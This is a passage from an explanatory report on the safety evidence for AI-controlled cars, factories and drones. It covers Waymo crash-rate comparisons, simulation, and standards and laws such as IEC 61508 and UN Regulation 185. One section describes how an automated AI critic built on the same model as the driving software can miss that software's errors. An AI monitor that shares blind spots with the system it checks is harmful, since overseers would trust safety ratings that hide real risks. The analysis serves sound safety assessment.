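In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the crashes they judged reportable, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles of driving. The study is a preprint that has not yet completed peer review.

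| Comparison | Crashes per million miles, Waymo | Crashes per million miles, human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–75% |
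| Teoh and colleagues: injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68–89% |

The intervals in the Waymo rows were calculated for this report from the published totals, using a Poisson distribution and treating the human benchmark as exact. The first row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Even so, chance alone is very unlikely to explain any of these differences.

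The figures cover the whole service, including its conventional software, maps and remote workers, so they do not show how safe the learned models would be without those parts.

### Who supplies the data?

Waymo has a commercial interest in a good result, and it supplies both the mileage and the crash reports. Sceptics warn that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Teoh and colleagues, for example, cite a consent order between NHTSA and Cruise, which had not fully reported the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

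Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and that anyone can recalculate its results from the published files. Serious crashes are also hard to hide, because they usually involve other people and the police. But Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on Waymo's mileage data, so their study is only partly independent.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses a method that needs no mileage data. It divides the number of times cars hit another car from behind by the number of times they are hit from behind. For crashes between two human-driven cars, this ratio is 1 across all drivers, because each crash involves one car that hits and one that is hit. In the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all operators, the ratio was 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one case of hitting another car for every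 eight of being hit. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could lower this ratio by causing more drivers to hit them from behind, though Jang found no sign of this in the data.

### Are the roads and the reports comparable?

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense districts, while the figure from Teoh and colleagues covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Waymo's comparison and about 76% fewer in the comparison by Teoh and colleagues.

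Neither comparison includes freeways. Waymo's cars now drive on them, but the company says they have too few freeway miles for a comparison. The published safety figures therefore leave out the type of road involved in the construction-zone recall. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results also provide little evidence about safety in snow, which is rare in these cities.

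Differences in reporting mostly make Waymo look worse, because driverless-car companies have had to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore. Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes makes its cars look better by raising the human crash rate. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

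Changes in reporting rules can also create a false trend. The *Los Angeles Times* found that Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. NHTSA raised the minimum damage at which a crash must be reported in June 2025, so part of the drop may come from less damaging crashes no longer being reported rather than better driving.

Another difference is that driverless cars sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 28% of driverless-car crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44% when the driverless car had someone on board, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with a deployed airbag fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

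Average human drivers are also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a driverless service safe. Newer human-driven cars are a harder comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for the latest generation of human-driven cars. Waymo also took part in that study.

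### Too few fatal crashes

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its cars are known to have been involved in two fatal crashes up to June 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla driver caused a multi-vehicle crash that involved an empty Waymo, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). In Arizona later that year, a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either crash, or in a third in Dallas in August 2026.

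The human benchmark counts every car in a crash regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include the first two. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, just above the 5% cutoff that researchers usually require. The record is encouraging, but it does not yet show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths.

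Waymo's record also does not carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' rate, while Cruise's was significantly higher.

### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and meets a flooded fast road once every ten million miles. If its cars drive into the water and injure someone every time, this adds 0.1 crashes per million miles. The total of 0.77 is still 80% below the human rate of 3.77. But if human drivers make this mistake one time in ten, the fleet is ten times as dangerous as human drivers on flooded fast roads.

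A fleet's cars share software, so they can repeat such a failure until the company fixes it. A crash rate averaged over all miles barely reflects the failure if the situation is rare, and doesn't reflect it at all if no crash follows, as when Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes.

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, with reductions of 97% for crashes involving no other road user, 96% at intersections and 48% for rear-end crashes. For crashes involving cyclists, Teoh and colleagues estimated a rate 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below to 269% above. In Waymo's larger data set, its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. Driving more miles can provide enough data to measure the risk to cyclists, but probably not the risk in a situation as rare as a flooded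 road.

### Simulated driving

Developers can create rare situations in a simulator instead of waiting for them. In a closed-loop simulation, other road users react to the car, so a test can show whether braking for one vehicle causes a collision with another. A replayed recording cannot show this, because its traffic moves the same way whatever the car does.

Waymo uses a generative model for this purpose, the Waymo World Model, which engineers adapted from Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates matching camera images and lidar data. An engineer can change the weather with a written instruction, add road users, or test what would have happened if the car had not given way. Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of the crashes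 when it replaced the other driver.

Such tests can find dangerous behaviour before it harms anyone, but simulated miles cannot replace road miles in the 3/r rule, because the simulator may be wrong. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards an obstacle 17 metres away. In the simulator, it brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 14 metres. If it can brake at only 6 m/s² on the real road, it needs 19 metres and hits the obstacle.

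Engineers can check a simulator by repeating real drives in it and comparing the simulated sensor data, braking distances and behaviour of other road users with the real ones. They can also test whether it predicts how many crashes later happen on real roads. Waymo's announcement of the World Model includes no such results. For a tornado or an elephant on the road, there may be almost no real data to compare with the simulation.

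A simulator also helps only if someone tests the version of a danger that the cars will meet. The announcement, made no later than February 2026, shows a simulated suburban street under still floodwater. In April 2026, the Waymo car in San Antonio met moving water on a faster road.

### When the driver, simulator and critic share a model

Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles, more than any group of engineers could watch, so it uses an automated critic, an AI system that looks for dangerous, illegal or uncomfortable driving in simulation and on the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* warns that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". It also describes the onboard validation layer as AI-based, so that layer is not purely conventional software.

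A critic built on the same base model as the driving software would reduce that risk much less. Suppose the base model underestimates how far cyclists swerve around potholes. The driving software then passes them too closely. The simulated cyclists swerve too little to cause a collision, and the critic rates the distance as safe, so simulating more miles would not expose the mistake.

Waymo's components share at least some of their learning. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows a single foundation model that produces both the car's actions and the predictions of what other road users will do. It is less clear how much the World Model and the critic have in common with it. Evidence from outside the shared model, such as real crashes, closed-course trials and human reviews, could expose the error with the cyclists. Waymo writes that there is no substitute for driving on real roads without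 a person in the car.

### What is missing for factories and drones

Even for cars, the public data have large gaps. No national rule requires companies to report their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the crash rate of a company that doesn't publish it. Companies also fill in the same crash report form differently. Jang found that Waymo entered "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who counted only the reports marked "None" would have found 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

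Much less evidence is available for factories and drones than for driverless cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined California's records of driverless cars, which combine compulsory crash reports with the miles driven, and calls this combination "unavailable elsewhere in the AI incident landscape". News reports are a poor replacement. Only two of the five changes in the trend of California's crash records also appeared in a database of AI incidents collected from the media.

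Under the zero-accident rule, the known tests can prove little. If Yokogawa's controller at the Japanese chemical plant ran for a full year without an accident, that would show with 95% confidence only that accidents happen less than about three times a year on average. DroneServer blocked all 62 forbidden commands in Ramos Silva and Burke's geofence test, but it could still let through almost one such command in 20.

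Operators could close part of this gap without waiting for accidents. A plant could record how many hours each version of a model has been in control, how often the safety layer rejected a command and how often a person intervened. A drone operator could record the same for each flight, as well as each time drones came closer together than the minimum distance. Rejected commands and interventions are much more frequent than injuries, so a dangerous change after an update would show up sooner. These counts would still miss errors that neither the safety layer nor the person noticed.

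## What do safety standards and laws require?

Long before anyone connected a generative model to a machine, engineers had methods for showing that a safety system was reliable enough. These methods belong to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system, such as an interlock that stops a press, working correctly. Most of them come from standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Official guidance, unlike laws, is not binding.

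| Document | Subject | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Voluntary standard | Second edition, 2010 |
| ISO 21448 | Road-vehicle hazards without a fault | Voluntary standard | 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Technical report without requirements | 2024, successor in draft |
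| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Voluntary standard | Revised in 2025 |
| Principles by CISA and eight other agencies | AI in industrial plants | Guidance | December 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Binding law | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| US Part 107 | Small drones | Binding law | In force |
| US Part 108 | Drone flights beyond the operator's sight | Proposed law | Final version due by 7 December 2026 |
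| EASA concept paper | Machine learning in aviation | Guidance | 2024, formal proposal in 2025 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving | Binding in countries that apply it | Not in force before late January 2027 |
| NHTSA crash reporting order | Crashes in the United States | Binding order | Current version since June 2025 |

### Integrity levels and their assumptions

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries base their own standards on it. It assumes that engineers can write down what a safety function must do, trace each requirement to a part of the program and a test, and calculate how often the hardware will fail.

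The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that a machine needs often or continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |
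| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Suppose that a guard interlock consists of a switch, a PLC and a relay that cuts the motor's power. They fail dangerously 1, 0.5 and 2 times in ten million hours. If any one of these failures disables the interlock, the rates add up:

(1 + 0.5 + 2) × 10⁻⁷ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is within the range for SIL 2, though the interlock's design and software must also meet the requirements for that level. Software doesn't wear out, so a coding error has no comparable failure rate. It causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development methods, such as reviews and structured testing, and makes them stricter at higher levels.

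A learned model fits only the hardware part of this scheme. Suppose a camera model has to stop a press when someone reaches in, and it misses one person in 10,000. If people reach in ten times an hour, it misses an average of 0.001 people an hour, which is 100 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The hardware calculation would count none of these misses, because the camera and processor are working normally. Engineers also can't trace the requirement "detect a person" to particular lines of code. The standard contains little about AI, but it advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

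### Standards for hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in a road vehicle when nothing is broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian in low sun. Developers look for unknown dangerous situations through analysis and testing, then reduce the danger by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive, much as Waymo kept its cars away from roads likely to flood. They must provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. But they cannot be certain they have found every dangerous situation, so a car may still encounter one they missed.

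ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. Developers must justify their training data, test the model, monitor it in use and combine the results into an argument that the model is safe enough. The specification does not set a general maximum error rate for functions such as pedestrian detection, so two companies could follow it and accept different levels of risk.

For machines in general, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI:

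- **AI inside a safety function**, such as a camera model that stops a press.
- **A conventional safety function around equipment that AI controls**, such as DroneServer's geofence.
- **AI that helps to design a safety function**, such as an LLM that writes an interlock program.

The older standards best fit conventional safety functions built around an AI system, because engineers can still specify, trace and test them. Engineers can also test an interlock program written by an LLM, but the program may be based on a wrong interpretation of the requirement.

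TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements for manufacturers. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will have a part on requirements, and BSI, the British standards body, lists it as applicable to all types of AI. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of another part, which contains examples. TR 5469 remains current until TS 22440 is published.

### Factories

The clearest official position on LLMs in factories is that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions." It comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, wrote with the NSA, the FBI and security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

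CISA's two main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that it can hallucinate, which would give operators false information and could lead to unsafe conditions or damaged equipment. Hallucination is also a concern when an LLM only advises a person. CISA adds that AI decisions can be hard to explain, that AI may respond too slowly, and that operators who rely on it may lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

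The guidance still allows AI elsewhere in a plant. It describes predictive models being used in the layers from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and LLMs mostly in business networks, where they might analyse data exported from the plant. The LLM on Hofmann and colleagues' coating machine works much closer to the equipment, since it changes values in the PLC. CISA describes typical uses here and does not prohibit others.

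CISA advises operators to test AI on separate equipment before using it in production, and to learn how often it gives false alarms or misses real problems. It also advises them to log the AI's decisions and set a threshold at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, but warns that problems can escalate before the person notices.

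The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate. CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly concern office computing rather than industrial plants. Monitoring an AI system's decisions would also do little about a mistake in a PLC program that an LLM wrote months earlier.

The EU Machinery Regulation is binding and replaces the EU's older machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body, not just the manufacturer, to assess any safety component whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether this covers a model that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale, since its behaviour no longer evolves.

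The special category is also limited to components that perform a safety function, so an LLM that chooses a machine's speed would normally fall outside it if a conventional interlock provides the protection. The manufacturer must still assess the risks of the whole machine, including the risk that the LLM chooses a wrong speed that the interlock permits.

ISO 10218 can help a robot manufacturer meet legal safety duties, though using the standard is voluntary. It requires evidence that functions such as emergency stops and speed limits are reliable enough. Even when these functions work, a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model can pick up the wrong object or knock a bottle of acid off a table while moving at a permitted speed.

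### Drones

Under Part 107, the binding US rule for small drones, most commercial operators have to keep their drones in sight unless they get a waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. A pilot also needs a waiver to fly several drones at once, so the rule already restricts swarms.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108 in August 2025 to allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. By law, the agency must issue the final rule by 7 December 2026. Shortly before that date, the White House was still reviewing the text it had received in July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

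The FAA's proposed drone rule would require operators to be certified and drones to identify themselves remotely and detect and avoid other traffic, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). Drones would stay at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and take off from places with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

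In some airspace, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. Many commenters objected that this would cause confusion. AVweb reports that the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's plans for avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

None of these proposals would catch an error in an LLM's interpretation of its mission, such as leaving out the school the drones should avoid. The final rule may not treat LLMs separately either. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the US transport department, said officials wanted to avoid tying the rule to particular technologies.

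In a 2024 concept paper, EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, asks developers to define the conditions in which a machine learning model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model. In November 2025 it began the formal process of turning this work into aviation specifications. The approach is better suited to a model that recognises runways than to an LLM that takes spoken orders, because nobody can define the full range of sentences an operator might use.

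### Cars

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted requirements for self-driving cars. The requirements have two versions with the same content but different legal effects, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One version, UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the other, which falls under a 1998 agreement that doesn't require members to accept each other's approvals.

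The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement of Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation enters into force unless more than a fifth of them object. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides how much of the text to adopt into its own law. The United States "almost certainly will not" adopt the text, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the US law firm Sidley.

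The main evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must describe where and in what conditions the car may drive, and test it in simulation, on a track and on roads. It must also show that its simulator is credible, undergo audits, record safety data and report problems after the cars enter service.

The car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is a higher standard than the average driver in the Waymo comparisons. But the draft that Sidley analysed sets no numerical limit, so the authorities must judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Because it takes so many miles to measure rare crashes, their judgement will depend heavily on simulation and the quality of the manufacturer's argument.

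Several problems remain for the next phase of the UN work, whose papers GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle rules, summarises:

- **Single-network driving:** Japan warns that when one AI model performs the whole driving task, its decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. It proposes discussing special requirements for such systems.
- **Remote help:** The United Kingdom suggests considering rules for what a car does when the remote support it expects does not arrive, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.
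- **Updates:** The Netherlands proposes regulating how companies manage AI, which would avoid the need to approve each model update again. Repairs could reach cars sooner, but the company's own tests would have to catch any new danger.
- **Early warnings:** The European Commission tested measures such as the distance to the vehicle ahead on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

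The European Union already has binding approval rules for automated driving. They require both tests and documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable risk, so approval depends on similar judgements.

The United States has no comparable federal approval for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the ordinary safety standards, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a defect. A binding NHTSA order also requires companies to report the more serious crashes within five days and other driverless-car crashes monthly, according to the agency. The duty applies if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, as PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains. A company must therefore report a crash even if the software handed over control a second earlier.

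The order collects information only after a crash, so it would not by itself reveal cars that drive into closed lanes without hitting anything. It is also weaker for cars that a driver supervises. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticises the 2025 version for no longer requiring companies to report a crash just because such a car needed towing.

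NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until at least July 2027. Possible topics include construction zones and remote assistance, both of which caused problems for Waymo.

### Should LLMs stay out of safety functions?

The argument for excluding LLMs is strongest where a simple rule already works, as in the test by Taukoor and colleagues. Replacing such a rule with an LLM would add new ways to fail without improving safety. Engineers would also have no accepted way to assign the LLM an integrity level.

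However, simple rules cannot detect a burning car or a worker lying behind a machine. Supporters of bounded use can argue that a learned model should be allowed to add protection in such cases, as long as it cannot remove any. For example, it could request a stop but never cancel one that an interlock had ordered. If the model missed a hazard, the machine would still have its existing protection, although needless stops could cause harm in traffic or in a chemical plant.

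An LLM can also be useful outside the safety function, as in Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, where the interlocks remained in place. This arrangement is compatible with CISA's position if the LLM makes no safety decisions. But its mistakes can still affect safety by making the plant rely on its shutdown system more often. When such demands are rare, the accident rate is approximately:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the shutdown fails

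If a plant's shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the plant needs it once every ten years, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. If an LLM's poor setpoints make the plant need it once a year, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as before. Engineers therefore have to include the LLM's errors in the plant's risk assessment even if the LLM has no safety function.
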